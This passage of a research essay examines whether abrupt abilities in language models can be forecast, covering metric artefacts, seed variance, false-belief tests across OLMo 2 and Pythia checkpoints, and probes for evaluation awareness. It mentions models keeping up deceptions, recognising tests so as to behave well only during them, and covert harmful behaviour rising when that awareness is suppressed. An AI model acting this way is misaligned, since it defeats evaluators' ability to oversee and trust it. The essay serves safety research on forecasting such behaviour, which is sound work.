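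Finally, they created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. In another experiment, transformers improved steadily with size at classifying single handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when they had to classify several in a row without a mistake.

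These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump came from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Gaps between the tested models can also exaggerate a jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that most published jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points and very few go from chance to above 90%. Both of its examples of such large jumps compare models that differ about tenfold or more in training computation. Models in between might have had intermediate scores.

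The same paper objects that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. The harsh metric also often matters more in practice. A deceptive agent that must give ten consistent answers fails if one of them exposes the lie, so the chance of getting through all ten is a better measure of the danger than the quality of each answer, though the quality may be easier to forecast.

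### A threshold that remained under smoother metrics

Kendiukhov cites Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) on loss thresholds. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. For three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they also tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens.

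Scores on eight datasets improved steadily as the training loss fell. The other four datasets contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, in both languages. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually rather than jumping to a high level.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option still began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it has to be compared with the score for guessing. For a question with four options it is

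$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_j - \hat y_j)^2$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. A model that gives 70% to an arbitrary option and 10% to each of the others scores 1.02 on average. It could improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

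This is consistent with the results above the threshold, where the Brier score fell but remained no better than 0.75. A smooth curve can therefore be misleading too, and some of LaMDA's steady improvement under the Brier score might have the same cause.

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so a developer using different data would have to find the threshold again.

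### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size, which can make a gradual trend look abrupt. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size might well see 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%.

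Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers. They trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. With increasing model size, the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

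One underlying change was abrupt. No run succeeded until the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single run per size would probably have overestimated that minimum.

The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact match did not cause them.

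Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomised differently. They then trained each version on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored close to 0%. At 10%, some scored close to 0% and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all versions scored around 25% or higher.

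A score close to 0% means the model did not produce a valid option. The split therefore mostly reflects whether the model learned the answer format rather than whether it knew the answers. The 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, so they are weaker evidence of how much independent training runs would differ.

An experiment with grammar is closer to the problem of forecasting strategic behaviour. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The English rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and the other depends only on word order. On new sentences where the rules give different results, most six-layer models followed the English rule every time, but some with the same architecture and training data always followed the word-order rule.

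In contrast, the training loss of 80 language-model runs formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer may not be able to tell from the overall loss which runs have acquired an ability. A circuit that distinguished those runs early would provide information that the loss curve doesn't, but Zhao and colleagues did not look for one.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth average

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. If a model learns many skills at different times, each skill may appear suddenly while the average loss declines steadily.

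Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes. It divides the change in loss on each example among different directions in the space of the model's weights. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the share of the change in the loss on example $x$ that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

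$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \left(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\right)\left(b \cdot \Delta\theta\right)$$

where $\nabla L(x)$ describes how the loss on that example responds to small changes in the weights. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It then groups examples whose losses change in a similar way along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped answer digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the digits in any group required a carry, compared with 97% in one of POLCA's groups. About 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

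POLCA produces separate groups for each direction, so it has more chances to find one that matches carrying, and the comparison of 97% with 51% may overstate its advantage. Still, it also found groups matching grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model of English. Neither model is large, and finding the directions takes a lot of computation. POLCA also uses checkpoints from the whole run to choose the directions, so in this form it explains past training but does not forecast what comes next.

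Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order of events. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, an early transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Standard BERT seemed to improve at the same time at using short and long stretches of context. A version whose training discouraged attention between grammatically related words improved first at using the longest stretches and then at using shorter ones. The difference may not be real, because the checkpoints of standard BERT were further apart at that stage.

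### Whether a change is abrupt and whether it is predictable

A test score can jump even when the mechanism behind it grew gradually, as in modular addition. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually began to act like induction heads, with no single head switching on suddenly. The heads' contributions largely added together and produced a sharp improvement.

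Whether anyone could have predicted the change is a further question:

| Case | Test performance | Internal mechanism | What researchers can forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | jumps | grows gradually | no date, even with the circuit known |
| Copying repeated patterns | improves quickly | many heads can change gradually | the timing, from batch size and context size |
| Exam questions in Du and colleagues | flat, then climbs | not studied | the start, if the loss threshold is known |
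| Adding longer numbers in Zhao and colleagues | jumps in some series of runs | not studied | perhaps the share of runs that succeed |

Loss thresholds can make an abrupt change predictable. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters roughly follows $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where the other three symbols are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If an ability appears below a loss of $\eta$, the developer can solve

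$$L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = \eta$$

for the size at which it should begin to appear. But the developer needs to know $\eta$ from a model that already has the ability. Models still above the threshold give no sign of where it is.

A smooth curve may also be hard to use for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects accuracy per token to rise smoothly, but predicts 0.97 when the true value is 0.94. For a ten-token answer, the forecast exact-match rate is 74% and the actual rate is 54%. For 100 tokens, the forecast is 4.8% and the actual rate is 0.2%, so an error of three percentage points per token makes the forecast more than 20 times too high. Similarly, a small error in estimating how well a model handles each exchange could lead to a large error in predicting whether it can maintain a deception throughout a long conversation.

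### Cut-offs on circuits and attention heads

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, and check whether altering it changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities in a well-known list have not been tested this way.

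However, internal measurements can create false jumps of their own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem. Suppose an underlying score grows smoothly with the scale $s$, as in

$$z_s = a \log s + b$$

but researchers record only whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The record then changes from 0 to 1 at a single point. The same thing happens if $s$ stands for training steps and $z_s$ measures how strongly an attention head performs its function.

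Even before anyone applies a threshold, attention weights can rise steeply. Suppose a head reads 100 tokens and gives 99 of them a query-key score of 0. As its score for the correct token increases in equal steps, the attention to that token changes as follows:

| Score for the correct token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.97 |

Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit when its attention reaches 50 times an even share, which is 0.5 with 100 tokens. This head would reach that cut-off at a query-key score of about 4.6, although the score was rising no faster there than anywhere else. The attention curve still reflects a real change in the model, because the model copies information in proportion to attention. But a researcher who also tracked the query-key score could see the head developing earlier.

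Rules for circuit membership have the same weakness. Under Li and Subramani's 10% rule, two components with nearly equal scores can swap places at the cutoff, so the circuit appears to change when the computation has hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues could have found circuits that differed in size or formed at a different time if they had set a performance requirement other than 80%.

A mechanism with several steps can also produce a curve like the one from exact-match scoring. The belief-tracking lookback needs up to three steps. If each of three steps worked 50% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would work 12.5% of the time. At 80% per step it would work 51% of the time, and at 95%, 86% of the time. Researchers who measured only whether swapping activations changed the final answer could miss much of the early progress in the individual steps.

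Averages can instead hide a real jump. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so if one head's score suddenly rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.007. Researchers do not seem to have measured how much the choice of metric has affected published accounts of when circuits form. They could check by reanalysing the raw scores from saved checkpoints, without training new models.

### Checking a reported jump

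Researchers who see false-belief performance or a belief-tracking circuit appear suddenly could make the following checks:

- Plot a continuous score as well as accuracy, and mark the level of guessing. For a story about moved keys, this could be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two places, or how far an intervention shifts it.
- Train several models from different seeds and report every result. If 30% of runs acquire the ability, five runs have about a 17% chance of all missing it. With ten runs, the chance is about 3%.
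- Save checkpoints close together around the change.
- Keep the result for each example. A steady average could conceal a sudden improvement on stories where the character misses the move, and a sudden average could come from one easy type of story. Rewording the questions would show whether the model had only learned a particular format.
- Test whether the mechanism causes the behaviour, both before and after the jump. A stronger test interferes with the mechanism during training. In the BERT experiments, Barez and colleagues report, suppressing the attention pattern that formed before the grammatical ability delayed the ability itself.

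## When false-belief performance appears across checkpoints and sizes

Three studies published in 2026 measured false-belief performance in open models of many sizes, and two followed it through training. None traced the circuit behind it, but they show when the behaviour appears, which a forecaster has to know before judging whether a circuit came first.

### The shared test

All three studies used passages that Sean Trott and others wrote for an experiment in 2023. In one scenario, David puts wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve it. The passage stops just before naming a place, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge".

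There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, which makes 192 passages. Half are false-belief passages like this one. In the true-belief half, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves. The last sentence is either explicit ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implicit, mentioning only an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The versions also vary which place the passage names first and which it names last, so a model that always picked the most recently named place would score 50%.

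The score for each passage is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

where the start is the garage and the end is the fridge. A positive value is correct if David has a false belief, and a negative value is correct if he has a true one. When 613 people completed one passage each, they were right 82.7% of the time.

### Size and training both matter

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested checkpoints from four Pythia models and three OLMo 2 models on a false-belief task. The Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance throughout training, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 didn't learn the task either. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in the main stage of pretraining.

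The largest Pythia model favored the wine's real location rather than answering at random, and whether David had seen the move made almost no difference. Averaged over its checkpoints, the model got 34% of the false-belief passages and 64% of the true-belief passages right. This means it chose the garage 34% of the time when David had missed the move and 36% of the time when he had watched it.

Pythia's failure may be due to its much shorter training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, report that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens before its score settled above chance. Pythia's training ended at about that point. The two suites also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't show whether a longer Pythia run would have learned the task.

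Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested grammar, which the model learned much earlier, by checking whether it preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair. In the main text, they report 80% accuracy on this test at 0.05% of the training tokens and above-chance false-belief performance at 12.5%. They describe the second figure as about 25 times the first, but it is 250 times. Their appendix gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for false beliefs, a ratio of at least 12. The 0.05% may be a slip for 0.5%, which would be about 20 billion tokens and would make the ratio 25. On any of these figures, above-chance false-belief performance took at least ten times as many training tokens as grammar.

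The date of the false-belief ability is less certain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues place it in roughly the first eighth of training for the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Rivière and colleagues describe a late improvement. The small size of the improvement may explain the disagreement. On 192 passages, a model that guesses will often score anywhere from 43% to 57%, and the range is wider if it tends to get passages from the same scenario right or wrong together. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter model averages 57% at the end of the main training stage. Its scores also varied considerably between checkpoints, so a slightly different definition of "above chance" could move the date by hundreds of billions of tokens.

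The 13-billion-parameter model changed more abruptly. Near the end of the main stage, Rivière and colleagues saw its accuracy suddenly rise on implicit false-belief passages and fall on explicit true-belief passages. The underlying log-odds shifted too, so the accuracy cut-off did not create the jump. But a general shift towards answering with the start location would produce both changes without any improvement in tracking what David knows. A forecaster who plotted only false-belief accuracy could mistake such a shift for a new social ability.

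### Facts about the scene come first

To work out what David believes, a reader needs to know where the wine was, where it went and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested for this knowledge by adding new final sentences to the passages. Two covered where the object was at the start and at the end, and the other two covered who put it in its first location and who moved it to the second.

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generally learned to answer the questions about location before it improved on false beliefs, and it answered them more accurately. It also did well when asked who had moved the object, but it failed when asked who had put the object in its original place, because it kept naming the person who moved it later. In the wine story, it would name Marta for both questions. This bias lasted throughout pretraining and remained when the two questions had matching wording.

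A model can correctly answer who moved the wine by always naming Marta, without understanding the passage. The evidence that scene facts come first therefore comes mainly from the two location questions, which are more convincing because their answers differ and the passages balance the order in which the places appear.

The 13-billion-parameter model also failed on Marta's own belief. She moved the wine, so she always knows where it is, but when the passage ended with a sentence about what she thinks, the model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. The only other model to make this error was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters. In the statistical analysis, the main effect of "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong place by about nine. The 13-billion-parameter model was also more likely to choose the wrong place for Marta when David had missed the move, although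 his absence doesn't affect what she knows.

The order is still useful to a forecaster. Questions about where things are take little effort to ask, and a checkpoint that can't answer them is unlikely to track beliefs about where things are. Answering them correctly is a much weaker signal, because it doesn't show whether or when the ability to attribute beliefs will appear.

### A learned response to "thinks"

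Kouwenhoven and colleagues separated the results by the final sentence. The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the end of the main stage. Each figure is based on 48 passages.

| Parameters | False belief, explicit | True belief, explicit | False belief, implicit | True belief, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 7B | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
| 13B | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
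| 32B | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

Explicit false-belief accuracy rises from 29% to 98%, but explicit true-belief accuracy falls from 75% to 35% over the same range. The larger models mostly answer "garage" after "David thinks", even if David watched Marta take the wine out of the garage, so the rise in false-belief accuracy may not reflect a steadily developing ability.

The model's preference for one place can be removed by comparing how often it chooses the start location in the two conditions:

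$$S = p(\text{chooses start} \mid \text{false belief}) - p(\text{chooses start} \mid \text{true belief})$$

This score is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. A model whose answers don't depend on what David saw scores 0, whichever place it names more often, and a model that always answers correctly scores 1.

| Parameters | $S$, explicit | $S$, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7B | 0.25 | 0.04 |
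| 13B | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 32B | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, explicit false-belief accuracy rises by 38 percentage points, but $S$ falls from 0.25 to 0.13. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from a stronger preference for the start location. On the implicit passages, $S$ rises from 0.04 to 0.44. The final sentence of these passages doesn't contain the word "thinks", so a response to that word can't explain the increase. The larger models do respond more to whether David saw the move, but the explicit false-belief score is a poor measure of how much more.

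A model could plausibly learn this response from how people use "thinks". People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they are unsure that it is, or know that it isn't, and "Alex knows" when they agree. A model trained on such text could learn that the place named after "thinks" is often the wrong one. The implicit sentence may have the opposite bias, because a narrator who writes that David "goes to get the wine from the" may be about to name the fridge, where he actually gets it.

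Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether they could control the effect from inside the 7-billion-parameter chat model. At the last token, they took the difference between its activations on explicit passages and on the matching implicit ones. They call this difference, $v$, a "think" vector. They then changed the activation $h$ on each passage to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \lambda v$$

with $\lambda = 1$ to add the vector and $\lambda = -1$ to subtract it. For each scenario, they computed the vector from the other 11, so it could not contain the answer. The effects were strongest at layers 10 to 12.

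| Passage | Accuracy after adding the vector | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | rises | falls |
| False belief, explicit | falls | falls |
| True belief, implicit | falls | rises |
| True belief, explicit | changes little | rises |

If the vector simply pushed the model towards the start location, adding it would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, and subtracting it would do the reverse. Six of the eight results fit this pattern. One exception is the explicit false-belief case, where accuracy was already near its maximum.

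The experiment supports the idea that a learned association influences the answers. It does not show that the association comes from "thinks" alone, since the two final sentences also differ in other words, such as "in the" and "from the". A comparison with random vectors of the same length would also help. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports such a comparison for a similar kind of vector in Qwen2.5-3B. That vector switched the model's answer 48% of the time, but random vectors did so 16% to 58% of the time.

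### Evidence from 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 finished models from five families. In 14 of them, the model's probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, all versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, below the human score of 82.7%.

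Trott and colleagues compared finished models and found that accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training data had no significant effect, which appears to conflict with Rivière and colleagues' finding that size helped only with enough training. But architecture and data quality differ between model families along with data volume, so checkpoints from a single run are better for separating the effect of more training. Size, data and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy, so the trend with size would give a rough forecast at best.

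People also chose the start location more often after the explicit sentence, which uses "thinks", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models. The bias is therefore not evidence that a reader cannot track beliefs. But people responded more strongly than any of the models to what the character had seen.

Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in which Prakash and colleagues mapped the lookbacks for belief tracking. The model answered more than 90% of Prakash's questions correctly but only 73.4% of Trott's passages. A model can therefore have a working mechanism for tracking beliefs in one kind of story and still make many errors in another. Researchers who used Trott's passages to decide when the ability arrived could have concluded that it was still incomplete.

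The result also depends heavily on how difficult the test is. On Steele and colleagues' shorter stories about a painted cup, the three models with 3 billion parameters failed or relied on the order of events, while the three with 7 billion answered correctly in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, two older commercial models, made no errors. The low scores in Trott and colleagues' sample therefore don't indicate the limits of current commercial models.

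### What training after pretraining changes

A forecast from pretraining checkpoints may not hold for the released model. After pretraining, OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned it on example answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Rivière and colleagues found that this fine-tuning markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on implicit false-belief passages but hardly changed its results on explicit ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that smaller OLMo 2 models improved somewhat on false beliefs, while the 32-billion-parameter model improved least on them and got clearly worse on true beliefs.

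Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared 17 models and found that instruction tuning reduced the performance gap between explicit and implicit passages, while further training for reasoning increased it. Reasoning models did better than instruction-tuned ones overall but worse on implicit false-belief passages. A higher average score can therefore hide a decline on the passages whose wording helps least.

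Targeted training can raise scores far more. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 theory-of-mind questions, including some about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another thinks, up to three levels deep. On questions four levels deep, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 88%. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46%.

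This improvement does not seem to require careful reasoning about each character. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and let them write out their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 41% to 79% while its responses became 88% shorter. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long explanations, and one of them described more coherently what each character knew. Computer programs generate many of these stories from templates, so a small model could learn rules that work only for those templates. Short responses don't prove that it did, since it could also track beliefs internally.

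The half-billion-parameter model's score before this training would have led a developer to greatly underestimate its score afterwards. An internal signal might have predicted the later score better if the training drew on an existing mechanism, but not if it created a new shortcut. Lu and colleagues did not examine the circuits to find out which happened.

### A better behavioural target

The difference score $S$ removes a general preference for one place, but a model could still score well without connecting the right knowledge to the right person. For example, it might have learned to answer "garage" whenever a passage mentions that somebody was away. The errors about Marta suggest this is a real possibility for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

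Researchers could check by calculating $S$ twice, once with a final sentence about David and once with a final sentence about Marta, and subtracting:

$$T = S_{\text{David}} - S_{\text{Marta}}$$

David's absence should change the answer about David but not the answer about Marta, so perfect tracking gives $T = 1 - 0 = 1$. A model that reacts to the absence the same way whoever's belief is in question gives $T = 0$. Rivière and colleagues already have both sets of answers for the final checkpoints and many earlier ones, so they could calculate $T$ without running any new models.

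A low $T$ at an early checkpoint might also mean only that the model cannot follow the format. At the end of the main stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got just 4% of the implicit false-belief passages right. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, the finished base model answered 90% of questions about a stated belief and 97% of questions about reality correctly after a few worked examples. Their task was easier, but the examples also helped, since without them the base models tended to repeat the colour mentioned last. Researchers should therefore test early checkpoints both with and without worked examples.

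### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tracked the lookbacks through pretraining. One obstacle is that the Llama and Qwen models Prakash and colleagues studied do not appear to have public pretraining checkpoints. Pythia has public checkpoints and the best-mapped circuits, but it performs at chance on the false-belief passages.

The gap is narrower than this suggests because OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints and contains the router that Steele and colleagues found. When they removed the router's directions for belief while running the finished model normally, correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. Removing random directions left the answers intact.

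*One mechanism for many mental spaces* also reports a related router in Pythia-2.8B that handles beliefs as well as other contexts. Pythia-2.8B therefore has part of the mechanism for keeping a stated belief separate from the facts, even though larger and smaller Pythia models cannot infer a false belief from what someone saw. A warning based on this router alone would probably have been a false alarm for the whole suite.

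OLMo 2 is well suited to the full experiment. The finished 32-billion-parameter chat model fell below Prakash and colleagues' cut-off for studying a model, but it would still provide plenty of correctly answered stories. Testing the smaller sizes would show whether the mechanism also forms in models that never learn the task.

At each checkpoint, researchers would measure:

- **The behaviour:** $S$ and $T$ on explicit and implicit passages, and accuracy on the location questions.
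- **The binding and answer lookbacks:** the shift in probabilities from the swapped-pointer experiment with the drinks.
- **The visibility lookback and the router:** how far swapping or removing each one changes answers about what a character believes.
- **Controls:** the same interventions on stories without beliefs, and interventions on random directions.

The binding lookback will probably appear early, because even small models can link people to objects, and the location questions depend on similar links. The visibility lookback is a better candidate for early warning because it deals with who saw what. If its effect began to grow hundreds of billions of tokens before $T$ did, developers would have useful lead time. If the two rose together, the circuit would add little to the behavioural test, as with the attention head for stated beliefs in Pythia-1B. If the visibility lookback also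 formed in the 1-billion-parameter model, which never learned the task, it would be a false alarm there.

The choice of checkpoints would matter. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 18 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but none between steps 64,000 and 128,000 (roughly 270 and 540 billion tokens). Both of Kouwenhoven and colleagues' estimates for when false-belief performance rises above chance fall in that gap. Researchers would need many more checkpoints there, and more near the end of the main stage, where the 13-billion-parameter model changed suddenly.

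They should also continue through the shorter second stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change in false-belief performance during that stage, but the circuit for indirect objects in OLMo-2-1B became far less necessary. The mechanism behind a model's answers may therefore change even when the answers stay the same.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) is a small precedent for repeating one intervention at different points in training. It studies how the older OLMo-1B model chooses between a repeated name and a new one. The intervention replaces the activation at the name's second mention with one from a sentence where the name is not repeated. After 4 billion training tokens, this raised the model's preference for the correct name by 0.04 on a log-odds scale. In the finished model, it lowered the preference by 5.1. The original activation had gone from slightly weakening the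 correct preference to strongly supporting it, so researchers tracking a lookback should record the direction of the intervention's effect as well as its size.

Even a clear result from OLMo 2 would come from one training run at each size. A first replication could use OLMo 3, Amber or Crystal, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists as models with 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints. Amber's training data are mostly ordinary language, while Crystal's include much more code. Comparing the two could also show whether the order of events depends on how often the training text describes what people know.

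## Extrapolating an internal signal to larger models: evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is the best available case for testing whether an internal signal in small models predicts the same signal in larger ones, because researchers have measured its signal in dozens of models. They have mapped the lookbacks for belief tracking in only three, too few to fit a trend with size.

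Evaluation awareness also matters for strategic behaviour, because a model must be able to recognise tests to behave well only during them. This awareness makes behavioural tests less informative, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common. If the ability to recognise tests grows with model size, behavioural tests will be least informative for the largest models.

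### From prompt pairs to a score

Two studies used almost the same method and reached opposite conclusions about size. The method starts from 203 pairs of short prompts, each contrasting an evaluation with ordinary use, or deployment. One prompt asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation and offers "Yes" and "No" as answers. The researchers run all the prompts through a model and record the activations at every layer. For layer $\ell$, they subtract the mean activation on the deployment prompts from the mean on the evaluation prompts and scale the result to length 1:

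$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{eval}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{eval}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}} \rVert}$$

This direction serves as the probe. The researchers then apply it to 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know of their own circumstances. Half of the items resemble tests and half resemble real requests, such as a request for a lecture on a project-planning technique. The score of an item $x$ with $T$ tokens is the average

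$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

Each layer has its own AUROC for separating the two halves, and both studies report the best layer for each model.

### The claimed power law

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report results for 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They plotted the distance of each model's best AUROC from 0.5 against its size and found an upward trend. They call it a power law, which would mean that each doubling of size multiplies the distance by the same amount. They conclude that developers could use this trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

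The paper gives little evidence for a power law. Its graph has a smoothed trend line, but the paper gives no exponent and tests no prediction on a model left out of the fit. It names five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. These add up to ten, so the total of 15 may include Qwen 2.5 models that the main trend leaves out.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family because its results were unusual and its training data reportedly contained benchmark questions. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size, so excluding it makes the link between size and evaluation awareness look more general than it is. Even so, Heidari and colleagues and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) both cite the paper as evidence that evaluation awareness grows with size.

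### More sizes within each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 items came from an evaluation or from deployment. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the last layer.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
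|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
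| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma scores fall throughout. With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the gap between the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance. The decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be explained by chance.

The strongest signal comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) independently found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B also had the highest score, 0.860, in their 35-model comparison of probes.

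Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test items. They did not reproduce the rest of a question when given the first 60%, and the items were harder for all 11 models to predict than comparable questions. These checks can't rule out that the models had been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

Qwen 2.5 is the only model family that both studies tested, and neither found a steady rise in it. Manek did not test Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, so the upward trend in those families may be real, but it does not hold for open models in general.

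The probe scores also do not predict what the models answer when asked. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models have the best probe scores in their family but do no better than guessing. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.26, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models. Part of the mismatch for Llama 3.2 1B is due to only 60% of its answers being usable. But Nayan and colleagues also found no significant correlation (−0.11) in their larger sample with a different behavioural test, in which models had to say whether a conversation was an evaluation.

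### What the best layer was reading

In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best layer is the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention. At that point, each activation is only the token's starting vector. The model has not yet combined any words, so the average score depends on which words an item contains, not on their order or meaning. For this model, that is a simpler explanation than Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly, which would make it available earlier in the network.

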